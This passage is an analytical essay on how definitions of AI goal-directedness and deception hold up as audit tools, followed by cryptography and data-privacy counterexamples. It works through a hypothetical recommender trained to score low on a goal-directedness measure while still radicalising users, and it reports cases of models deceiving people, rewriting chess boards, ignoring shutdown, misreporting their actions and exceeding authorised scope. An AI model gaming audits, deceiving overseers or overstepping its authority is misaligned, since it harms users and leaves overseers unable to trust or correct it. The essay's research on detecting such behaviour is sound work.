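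False negatives in thinking can be more dangerous, because they may end up in an argument that a design is safe. Kenton and colleagues give two examples. The first is a 2021 proposal by Everitt and others that an article recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of each user, not for actual clicks. Everitt and others concluded that the recommender would then have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such user models often come from past clicks, which already reflect how people's opinions changed after earlier recommendations. The recommender could then still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The original diagram didn't specify where the user model came from, so it couldn't show whether this was the case.

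The second example is a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. If someone models only the critic as an agent, its goal is to make accurate predictions, and the analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward. This is wrong, because the actor uses the predictions to get more reward. The mistake disappears if the diagram shows the actor and critic as two agents, or the whole system as one. A definition can therefore miss an agent because of where someone draws the agent's boundaries.

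In measuring, a researcher can correct for either error by examining a sample more closely, as long as the error rate stays the same.

Which mistake is dangerous depends on what the label permits, and sometimes it is the false positive. Suppose a developer releases an agent only if tests show that it is strongly directed toward reaching doors. The agent that has learned to go to red things gets a perfect score if all the doors in the tests are red. Here the developer wants the label, so training will favor agents that wrongly receive it.

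### Would training produce it?

The Frankfurt-style case with the spare chess program is at least as contrived as the bottle cap. But something like it may be common among AI agents, while the bottle cap case doesn't arise when people train networks. When many agents work toward the same goal, removing any one of them may make no difference, because the others do its share. An auditor who tested them one at a time with the definition that Filan criticizes could clear every agent in a group that was attacking her company.

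Hubinger and colleagues try to predict when training will produce search and when it will produce heuristics. In their simplified model, training has a total amount P of optimization to spend on a network that has to handle N different situations. Giving the network the ability to do an amount x of searching costs f(x). Training spends the rest on heuristics, which it has to divide among the N situations, while the network can use its full searching ability in each one. The amount of optimization available in each situation is:

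(P − f(x))/N + x

With the invented figures P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best choice is x = N/2, up to a limit of 10. If there are 2 situations, x is 1, and heuristics provide 49.5 of a total of 50.5. If there are 20, x is 10, and search provides the entire total. The best choice therefore shifts from heuristics to search as tasks become more varied. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and wrote in 2019 that most networks of the time probably relied on heuristics.

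So a network of heuristics that pursues something harmful is an ordinary counterexample to the search definition. Developers could also make such networks more common by accident. Hubinger and colleagues expect that penalizing a network for long computation will discourage search, because training will then do more of the work in advance. A developer who penalized signs of search to make a system safer might get the same unwanted behavior from heuristics, and the audit would not detect it.

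MEG avoids this problem because it depends only on behavior, but it has other weaknesses that training could exploit. It can be misleadingly low if the system pursues something nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues partly address this for distant goals. They prove that if a system's actions affect a goal next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward the later goal. An auditor therefore doesn't have to look arbitrarily far ahead.

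If she doesn't know the goal, she has to search for the one that best explains the behavior. When she uses a neural network to represent possible goals, she may miss the best one, so the score she finds is only a lower limit on the true score. This is the more dangerous kind of error for an audit, because it can make a system look less goal-directed than it is.

Some randomness can also lower the score. In the world with the cliff, an agent that acted at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise took the best action scored 2.4 for the known goal. The best policy had scored 37.8 with a single goal square. Much of the difference is probably because a random step beside a cliff can make the agent fall. When MacDermott and colleagues searched for whatever goal best explained the behavior, the partly random agent still scored 26.1, so it would help an auditor to calculate both scores.

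### A recommender that learns to score low

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains systems to score low on one of these definitions, so this example is hypothetical. A company's recommender shows each visitor one of two articles, only one of which would make the visitor's political views more extreme. An auditor uses MEG to test whether the recommender is trying to make people's views more extreme.

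She first examines 1,000 recommenders that various companies trained only to get clicks. Of these, 899 ignore the effect on people's views and choose the extreme article half the time, so they score 0. Another 100 choose it 95 percent of the time and score:

0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.49

The last recommender always chooses the extreme article for the 1 percent of visitors who are easiest to influence, and it ignores the effect on everybody else. Overall, it chooses the extreme article 50.5 percent of the time, for a score of about 0.00005. If the auditor reports every recommender that scores above 0.1, she finds 100 of the 101 that push people toward extreme views, so her definition is excellent for estimating how common the problem is.

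The company then decides to train its next recommender to score low. It rewards the recommender for clicks and subtracts 200 times the MEG score:

| Recommender | Clicks | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people's views | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pushes nearly everyone | 150 | 99 | 51 |
| Pushes only the easiest 1 percent | 110 | 0.01 | 109.99 |

With the penalty, training favors the recommender that pushes only the people who are easiest to influence, instead of the one that pushes nearly everyone. Only one in a thousand of the recommenders the auditor examined was like this, and it was the definition's only false negative. If training finds it, every recommender the company makes this way will wrongly pass her test, although the definition hasn't changed.

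Even if the auditor guesses the right goal and measures whether the recommender pushes these visitors, the score rises only to 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, because MEG averages over all visitors. The penalty would be 1.4, and the selective recommender would still have the highest total, 108.6. She would have to calculate the score for these visitors alone, where it is 0.69. To do that, she needs to know who they are, and the recommender may have learned to recognize them from signs she has never thought of.

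She could also try the test that Kenton and colleagues propose. The company would retrain the recommender in a simulated world where people with extreme views click less, and she would check whether its choices changed. If it stopped pushing, the overall share of extreme articles might fall from 50.5 to 50 percent. Without knowing which visitors to look at, she would need about 180,000 decisions from each world to reliably distinguish that difference from chance, which a busy website could supply. But if the company also penalized differences between its choices in the two worlds during training, her second test would come under the same pressure as the first. Only a definition that Wentworth would call a true name would be safe to use in training.

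## Testing definitions of deception

An auditor who has identified an AI system's goals will also want to know whether it deceives people while pursuing them. Definitions of deception differ mainly in whether they require the deceiver to intend anything.

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. The definition leaves out the system's beliefs and goals because people disagree about whether AI systems have any. It covers regular patterns of behavior that produce false beliefs because the system is optimizing for something else, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. One of the paper's examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy* and tried to train to be honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North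 Sea, then promised England to defend it there. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany it was ready to attack.

### A bluff in three conditions

Francis Rhys Ward and others proposed a definition that does require intention in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it for games in which an agent S acts and another agent T then makes a decision. S deceives T about a proposition φ if:

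1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition explains belief and intention in terms of behavior. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. S intends to bring about an outcome through its policy if it would be willing to switch to some alternative policy, such as an honest one, were the outcome guaranteed to happen whatever S did.

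In their example, S is strong with a probability of 90 percent and otherwise weak. Only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T, who sees this, decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. In the solution that Sahbane and colleagues study, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets these points:

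| What a weak S does | If T attacks only after a retreat | If T never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

A weak S defends because defending gets it 2 and retreating gets it 1. If T were never going to attack, S would retreat and get 3, so S defends in order to prevent the attack. T falsely believes that S is strong, since it acts as though S were strong and would attack if it saw that S was weak. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the test for belief it doesn't believe that it is strong. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T.

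By the same test, S doesn't believe that it is weak either, even though it has just observed that it is. This doesn't matter here, because the third condition only requires that S not believe the false proposition. But the test would miss S if someone used it to look for agents that signal the opposite of what they believe.

Whether T is fooled is also debatable. If T knows that S always defends, T learns nothing from seeing S defend and still correctly puts the chance that S is strong at 90 percent. T holds back because that is the better bet, and the definition counts this as a false belief whenever the bet loses. However, poker players expect bluffs and still feel deceived when one works.

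### Mary's answer and four other cases

Philosophers have collected counterexamples to definitions of lying and deceiving for decades, and many of them have counterparts in AI. Park and colleagues themselves count flattery and the repetition of popular misconceptions as deception. The other verdicts in this table seem to follow from the definitions.

| Case | Park and colleagues | Ward's conditions |
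|---|---|---|
| Misleading true statement | Yes, if it is part of a pattern | Yes, if the speaker means to affect what the hearer does |
| Bald-faced lie that nobody believes | No | No |
| Role-play at the user's request | No | No |
| Sincere error that training rewarded | Yes | No |
| Flattery learned from approval | Yes | Only if the system flatters in order to get approval |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of a misleading truth. When John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, she answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him last night. Mary hasn't lied, but if John concludes that she didn't see Valentino, she has deceived him. A rule that only forbids an AI system from saying false things would let it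 answer as Mary did.

Ward's conditions also have a gap here, because they tie belief to action. If John would spend his evening the same way whether or not Mary had seen Valentino, under these conditions he believes nothing about it, and she hasn't deceived him. A chatbot could likewise give thousands of people a wrong idea that affects none of their present decisions.

In one example of a bald-faced lie, a witness gives false testimony because he is afraid of the defendant's friends. Everyone in court knows it is false, and he doesn't expect anyone to believe him. Fallis (2015) argues that such lies are not deceptive. Jennifer Lackey thinks all lies are deceptive in a broader sense, because the liar means to conceal information. Neither definition of AI deception covers the witness, because nobody in the courtroom acquires a false belief.

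That seems right for the witness, but it is awkward for safety tests, because the researchers running them usually know the truth. If a model deletes a file while they watch and then tells them it never touched the file, they aren't deceived, so by both definitions the model hasn't deceived anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) avoids this problem by defining strategic deception as systematically *attempting* to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. But then the researchers have to establish what the model was attempting. A behavioral definition could instead depend on what a user who hadn't been watching would have believed.

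Role-play is an easier case, because if a user asks a chatbot to play the murderer in a mystery game and it says it was in the library all evening, the user knows that this is part of the game. Philosophers treat actors the same way, unless an actor uses a line about his short life to convince the audience that he is really dying. Some researchers consider everything a language model says to be role-play. Park and colleagues reply that this changes little, because a system that unexpectedly takes on a deceptive role can still do harm.

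The two definitions disagree most clearly about sincere errors. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi mistakenly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. Many philosophers would say she misled him but didn't deceive him. Suppose the people who rate a chatbot's answers believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and training rewards the chatbot for agreeing. On Park and colleagues' definition this is deception, because the false beliefs are systematic and come from optimizing for approval. By Ward's conditions it isn't, as long as the chatbot acts as though the claim were true and would change its answer if it learned otherwise. A researcher could check by giving it good evidence against the claim and asking again. If it still tells people what they like to hear, its answer is closer to flattery than to a sincere error.

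Suppose a chatbot tells a user that his dull novel is brilliant. To apply Ward's test for intention, we imagine that the user will approve whatever the chatbot says. If it would then give its honest opinion, it was flattering him to get his approval. If it would still praise the novel, it is acting from habit, without intention. But training might never have produced that habit if raters had preferred frankness. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with its designers. Similarly, this chatbot may count as a deceiver only together with its training.

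In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. He has deceived her if it is enough that deceivers don't believe what they convey is true, as in Ward's third condition, but not if they must believe it is false. The same distinction matters for a coding agent that reports that all the tests passed without having run them.

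### Nim asks for an orange

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that many researchers attribute deception to AI systems too readily. They criticize research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers don't want. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her trainers took this for a new phrase. Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

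Summerfield and colleagues complain of anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and language that assumes the systems have intentions. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Park and colleagues cite this as strategic deception. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model, and that the transcript isn't public, so outsiders don't know what other hints the model got. Park and colleagues' own definition also requires a regular pattern, which a single episode can't establish.

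In another experiment, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. This fits the simple explanation that models follow instructions. A third study reported that models "hacked" chess games, but some of the hacks it counted were unexpected moves that may just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of games.

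They also propose a control for experiments in which a model has conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task no matter what and to shut itself down. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavers between desserts as often as it wavers about shutting down, the experiment hasn't revealed any special resistance to shutdown. This is a good control for claims about motives, but a model that ignores a shutdown command because it is confused still fails to shut down.

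Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that scheming would be so dangerous that researchers should accept any kind of evidence for it. They reply that the stakes shouldn't affect how researchers assess the evidence. That is right, but the stakes should affect how people act on the evidence. A developer who thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that a model is scheming can report that figure honestly and still decide not to release the model, since it may be worse to miss a dangerous system than to suspect a harmless one.

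Another objection is that even a model that deceives only on instruction is dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues consider this a much smaller risk, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. But so can people who want to commit fraud, which Park and colleagues list among the main risks of AI deception. Summerfield and colleagues partly accept a third objection, that AI improves quickly. They grant that including every possible control could delay a study enough to considerably reduce its impact.

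They were writing in 2025, when much of the evidence came from invented stories about blackmail or insider trading. A year later, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. Nobody can dismiss that attack as a response to a contrived story, though it is still unclear what motivated the agents.

### Labels that nobody can check

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to build deception detectors, including ones that examine a model's internal workings. To test a detector, they need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that researchers don't yet have enough of these.

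One difficulty is telling strategy from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out to play. If it keeps whining when its owner obviously doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues think that a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum than the poker player.

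Role-play causes more trouble for labels than for definitions, because a model may be role-playing when nobody asked it to. In a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. MASK would label this answer dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They warn that the question itself may have made the model notice that the scenario was artificial.

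A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini had come to believe this, though a researcher who knows that the model is Gemini might record its answer as a lie. By contrast, after a MASK scenario, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing.

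Wrong labels can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose a test set contains 100 transcripts labeled deceptive, of which 30 show real deception and 70 show role-play. A detector that flags all the real deception and none of the role-play scores 30 out of 100, while a detector that flags only the role-play scores 70. A developer who trusted the labels would choose the second detector, even though it misses all the real deception.

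Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem, including looking for statements that a model believes are false, whatever its intentions. These are easier to produce in experiments, but role-play and changed beliefs also make them hard to label correctly. A detector for such statements would not flag Mary's answer, though it might flag a direct denial if John asked whether she saw Valentino last night.

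Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A written plan to deceive someone is usually clear evidence of deception. But if researchers label a transcript deceptive only when it contains such a plan, they label all deception without a written plan as honest. A detector that only recognizes talk about deceiving people would then get a perfect score against those labels.

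Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. A chatbot that says one thing today and the opposite tomorrow gives no clue about which it believes. But if an agent says a file is worthless and then makes three backups of it, the backups suggest that it believes otherwise. They also accept that a detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but they object that, without good examples, nobody can show that it does.

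They leave flattery out of their definition because developers can measure it in a model's behavior and reduce it with ordinary training, whereas a strategic deceiver might undermine both the measurement and the training. This division of work is sensible, but it requires researchers to distinguish flattery from strategic deception, which is the problem they started with.

### A definition inside the training loop

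Sahbane and colleagues tried using Ward's definition in training. Their method, called shielding, works out the best policy for S and checks whether that policy is deceptive. If it is, S keeps the best honest policy found so far. In the game of attack and defense, S learned to bluff without shielding but learned the best honest policy with it.

For comparison, they trained S as if it had no influence on T, which also stopped the bluffing. But in another game, S knows a number that T has to guess, and S can gain only by affecting the guess. With this method S learned nothing useful in that game, because the method rules out teaching and honest persuasion along with deception. Shielding still let S learn to report the number truthfully, so the more precise definition reduced performance less.

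The check goes through every possible situation, and the guessing game has only six, so the check meets the worst-case standard within the game. However, it covers only deception about the proposition φ, which somebody has to specify in advance. The number is the only thing S could mislead T about in a guessing game, but a language model can mislead people about almost anything.

Developers of larger systems would have to rely on an imperfect detector. Training a model against such a detector can produce behavior that passes it but is still deceptive. *Contrastive representation learning for self-supervised deception detection in edge LLMs* acknowledges this risk for its own detector.

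### Why OpenAI kept a model back

A developer can also use a definition of deception to decide whether to release a model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behavior than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

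Little else about the tests is public. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal didn't name. The news reports don't give the scores, the level OpenAI required or its definition of deception.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* also reports the UK's AI Security Institute's results for the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulated tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, that model completed unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs and sometimes invented identities to deceive developers. The institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, in which case someone could argue that it was role-playing. The institute could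 still establish, without settling whether the model meant to deceive anyone, that it had attacked targets its instructions ruled out.

OpenAI may not have needed a precise definition of deception either. Suppose it compared 1,000 of each model's reports with records of what the model had done, and found 20 false reports from the old model and 50 from the new one. The extra 30 might be lies, guesses like Michael's or honest mistakes, but all of them would misinform users who relied on them, and GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to work with less supervision. That is a good reason to delay a release, even if some of what OpenAI calls deception is only carelessness.

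Approving a model takes more than this. A low rate of false reports in tests is reassuring only if the model is just as accurate when it doesn't suspect a test as when it does, and if the remaining false reports aren't about the things that matter most. Mary would also do well on a test that only compared her statements with the facts.

Scope is no easier to define. If a user asks an agent to fix a bug and it installs software to do so, it is unclear whether it has exceeded its authority. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, and Jain said it was hard to find the right balance. A developer who counted every unrequested step as a violation might end up with an agent that constantly asks for permission.

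OpenAI plans to investigate why the model got worse, which makes the distinctions between kinds of false report important. An agent that loses track of what it has done may need better records, but one that hides what it has done needs a different remedy, because better records might only help people catch it. If OpenAI instead trained the model until it did well on the same two evaluations, the good result would be weaker evidence about the model than the earlier bad result was.

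## What became of contrived counterexamples in cryptography and data privacy

Cryptographers and privacy researchers have worked for decades with definitions that people deliberately attack. One contrived counterexample in cryptography seemed harmless for 27 years, until three researchers used a related trick against a proof system already on the market. In data privacy, some researchers kept repairing a definition after each counterexample, while others started again with a different kind of definition.

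### A function made of coin flips

A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The output looks random, but anyone can calculate it. It is hard to prove that a scheme is secure with a real hash function, so Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, proposed a shortcut. The designer imagines that everybody, including the attacker, can consult a random oracle, which answers each new question with fresh coin flips and gives the same answer if anyone repeats the question. She proves her scheme secure with this oracle, then replaces the oracle with a real hash function.

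Bellare and Rogaway warned that a proof in the random oracle model doesn't guarantee that a scheme is secure with a real hash function. Many cryptographers still believed that any attack on a scheme with such a proof would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function, not a flaw in the scheme's structure. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, disproved this by constructing schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function.

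Suppose a program for signing messages queries the oracle on each message m and compares the answer with f(m), where f is some real hash function. If the two match, the program reveals its owner's secret key; otherwise it signs the message as usual. With a random oracle and 256-bit answers, the chance of a match is 1 in 2^256 per message, so the key is safe. But if the owner replaces the oracle with f, every message produces a match, and the program reveals the key.

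She could try to avoid this by choosing her hash function at random from a large family after the program is finished. Each function in the family has a seed s, which she publishes so that everyone can calculate f_s. Canetti and colleagues get around this in three steps:

1. The program treats the message itself as a seed and compares the oracle's answer with f_m(m). An attacker asks it to sign the message s. Since f_s has replaced the oracle, both values are f_s(s), and the program reveals the key.
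2. The message names a family as well as a seed, so the attack works whichever family the owner chose. But the program now has to run any hash function that a message describes, which can take too long.
3. The attacker does this calculation himself and attaches a short proof that the values match. The program only has to check the proof, which is quick.

Canetti and colleagues call these schemes "unnatural" and don't claim that any published scheme has the same flaw. But they can modify practically any scheme this way without making it less secure in the random oracle model, so a good scheme and a sabotaged copy can both be proved secure in that model.

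Canetti and colleagues had hoped to define what makes a hash function good enough to replace the random oracle. The minimal requirement seemed to be that if it is practically impossible to find an input with some rare relationship to its output under a random function, it is also practically impossible under the real one. But no family of hash functions meets this requirement for inputs of every length. One relationship that breaks it is "the output equals f_x(x)", where x is the input and f_x is the function in the family with seed x. This relationship is rare under a random function, but under the real function it always holds when the input is the published seed. This rules out the general definition they wanted, so they suggested looking for narrower properties that are enough for particular uses.

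### A warning or a curiosity?

The three authors disagreed about what to conclude, so each wrote a separate conclusion. Canetti called the random oracle model a bad abstraction. Goldreich thought the model could expose bad designs but that a proof in it was no evidence of security, and he advised leaving such proofs out of publications until people stopped misunderstanding them. Halevi still preferred standards based on schemes with such proofs, because the proofs rule out a broad class of attacks. He considered that attacks on these schemes might turn up later, but thought this would become less likely with every year that passed without one. He also wanted to see "less artificial" examples of the model failing.

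Seventeen years later, Koblitz and Menezes argued in *The random oracle model* (2015) that there was still no evidence that a proof's need for random oracles indicates a real weakness. They gave several examples of protocols whose designers had avoided random oracles and introduced weaknesses the original protocols didn't have. This is a stronger defense than calling the counterexamples artificial, because it considers what people do after they reject a definition. Turner made a similar complaint about alignment researchers who abandon simple methods because of speculative dangers.

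Ordinary flaws also did damage before contrived ones. Canetti and colleagues mention MD5 as an example of a good hash function, but in 2004 researchers found different inputs with the same MD5 output, a flaw unrelated to contrived signature schemes.

### A program that knows the question

Halevi's less artificial example appeared in 2025. It concerns proof systems, which let a server convince others that it ran a program correctly without their rerunning it. In the interactive version, the server commits to a record of its work, and a checker then asks a random question about it. The Fiat-Shamir transformation, introduced in 1986, removes the interaction by having the server hash its commitment and use the output as the question. If the hash function behaves like a random oracle, the server can't predict the question before it commits.

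Suppose a server claims that a program's two outputs are both 0. The checker picks a random number r from an enormous range and tests whether the first output plus r times the second is 0. If the outputs are really −3 and 1, the test fails unless r happens to be 3. But a program that knew r could output −r and 1:

−r + r × 1 = 0

It would pass the test, although neither output is 0 unless r is.

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack that, in simplified form, relies on a program that includes the proof system's hash function. This is possible because a hash function is a calculation. While the program runs, it uses the hash function to work out the checker's question and produces outputs that fit. The attack works whichever hash function the system uses. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies*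 (2025), the attack got a commercially available proof system to certify false statements, although the system is provably secure in the random oracle model.

A stronger version of the attack starts with any program and builds a second one that gives the same output for every input. The attacker can then "prove" any output he likes for the second program. Testing that program on millions of inputs would reveal nothing wrong, because the two programs differ only in how they calculate their answers.

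The attack needs a program built for the purpose that can do the calculation that produces the question. It doesn't break any hash function or let anyone forge proofs about an ordinary program written by somebody else. The result applies to proof systems based on a popular protocol called GKR. Many digital signatures also use Fiat-Shamir, but the result doesn't apply to them.

People disagree about how practical this is. The paper's subtitle is "Practical Attacks on Fiat-Shamir", while *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, on Matthew Green's cryptography blog, is part of a series on "theoretical weaknesses". *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* (2025) warns that idealized models can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on Bruce Schneier's security blog, describes the new situations as slightly less weird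 than the old ones but "still highly contrived" and unlikely to lead to real attacks.

Eylon Yogev, a cryptographer at Bar-Ilan University, told Quanta Magazine that he thought criminals could easily use the attack to steal money. Canetti suggested that it might be time to reconsider other results that cryptographers think they have proved.

The program is contrived, as Schneier's blog says, but that protects only people who choose their own programs. If a service certifies programs that strangers submit, an attacker can submit a contrived one as easily as any other. Quanta Magazine reports that blockchains use related proof systems to certify calculations by outside servers, and that a lot of money depends on them.

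By the end of February 2025, Arnon and Yogev had proposed a repair in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*. In *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov traced a vulnerability in a real proof system to a simpler mistake, in which software calculated the protocol's last challenge incorrectly. Someone who protects such a system should probably check for mistakes like this first, but fixing them doesn't remove the weakness that the contrived programs exploit.

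### Three patients with the same disease

In data privacy, the contrived cases were never very different from ordinary ones. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released state employees' hospital records without names. Latanya Sweeney identified the governor's record by matching date of birth, sex and ZIP code against a voter list. She and Pierangela Samarati then proposed k-anonymity, which requires every combination of such details in a table to appear in at least k records. A hospital can meet this requirement by publishing age ranges instead of exact ages and only part of each ZIP code.

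In this invented example, each row stands for three patients, so both hospitals' tables satisfy k-anonymity with k = 3:

| Hospital | ZIP code | Age | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 021xx | 20–29 | Lung cancer, lung cancer, lung cancer |
| First | 021xx | 30–39 | Stomach ulcer, gastritis, stomach cancer |
| First | 021xx | 40–49 | Diabetes, asthma, migraine |
| Second | 021xx | 40–49 | Diabetes, gout, anemia |

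A man who knows that his 25-year-old neighbor went to the first hospital can't tell which record is hers, but he can tell that she has lung cancer, because all three patients in her age group have it. In 2006, Ashwin Machanavajjhala and others proposed l-diversity to deal with such cases. In its simplest form, it requires every group to contain at least l different conditions.

The patients in their thirties have three different conditions, so their group satisfies l-diversity with l = 3. But all three are stomach diseases, so anyone who knows that a 35-year-old was a patient learns that he has one. In 2007, Ninghui Li and others proposed t-closeness, which requires the mix of conditions in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. Stomach diseases make up a third of the first hospital's records and all of this group's. If the distance is the difference between those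 shares, it is 0.67, so setting t to 0.2 would rule the group out.

Now suppose Carol, who is 44, went to both hospitals about the same illness. Diabetes is the only condition that appears in her group at both, so she has diabetes. t-closeness doesn't prevent this. If every group at the first hospital contained diabetes, asthma and migraine, and every group at the second contained diabetes, gout and anemia, each group would match its own hospital's overall mix exactly. Each table would meet the strictest possible version of t-closeness, but together they would still reveal Carol's condition.

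Philosophers similarly added conditions to the definition of knowledge after each counterexample. All three privacy definitions apply to a single published table, but what an attacker learns also depends on what he already knows.

### Protection that doesn't depend on the attacker

In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy. It appeared before t-closeness, so it wasn't the next repair in the series. It applies to the procedure that produces the published results, not to the results themselves. A procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible results:

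P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is small, every possible result is therefore almost as likely with Carol's record as with any other record in its place. This requires randomness, because a procedure without it would either ignore her record or sometimes reveal with certainty that it had changed.

An old survey technique for embarrassing questions satisfies the definition. Suppose researchers ask people whether they have ever stolen from an employer. Each person secretly flips a coin, and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has stolen says "yes" with a probability of 75 percent, and someone who hasn't with a probability of 25 percent. The largest ratio between the probabilities of the same answer is 3, so:

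ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

If an employer thought there was a 10 percent chance that a particular worker had stolen, her "yes" raises it to 25 percent. The researchers still get a useful estimate of the share of people who have stolen, p. The expected share of "yes" answers is 0.25 + 0.5p, so 35 percent saying "yes" suggests that 20 percent have stolen.

A hospital could instead add random noise to the number of patients with diabetes before publishing it. If an attacker knows every record except Carol's, the exact number would reveal whether she has diabetes. With a suitable kind of noise and ε = 0.1, an attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that she does can't become more than 52.5 percent sure from the published number. The noise changes the number by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 4,000 but makes a count of 12 useless.

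With differential privacy, the hospital no longer has to guess what the attacker knows or what he might calculate from the number. The engineers in the leaking radio example, who required zero mutual information, still had to know everything the adversary could observe. Differential privacy holds even if the attacker has other hospitals' tables. If those hospitals also use it, Carol can add up the values of ε to get a limit on how much all their results together could reveal about her record.

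### How large can epsilon be?

The definition doesn't specify how small ε has to be. Suppose an attacker who knows everyone else's record thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Carol has diabetes:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | His suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

A hospital that publishes 100 counts with ε = 0.1 each reaches a total ε of 10, which guarantees almost no protection against this attacker. The US Census Bureau used a total of 19.61 for the 2020 data that states use to redraw voting districts, which corresponds to a factor of over 300 million. That factor is only an upper limit, and the data may reveal far less about any one person. But the formula offers hardly any reassurance at values this high, so reassurance has to come from evidence from attempted attacks.

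Differential privacy also leaves out some things people might call privacy. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise the premium of a smoker who never took part. The guarantee limits how much one person's record can affect the results, so it doesn't cover conclusions that would be the same whatever that record contained. The guarantee is also weaker for groups. With ε = 1, the odds about one person can change by a factor of 2.7, but the odds about a family of four can change by a factor of 55.

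Software can also fail to do what the proof assumes. In 2012, Ilya Mironov showed that the way computers round numbers can leave traces in the last digits of the noise that may let an attacker recover the true count. As with the miscalculated question in the proof system, the definition was fine but the software didn't satisfy it.

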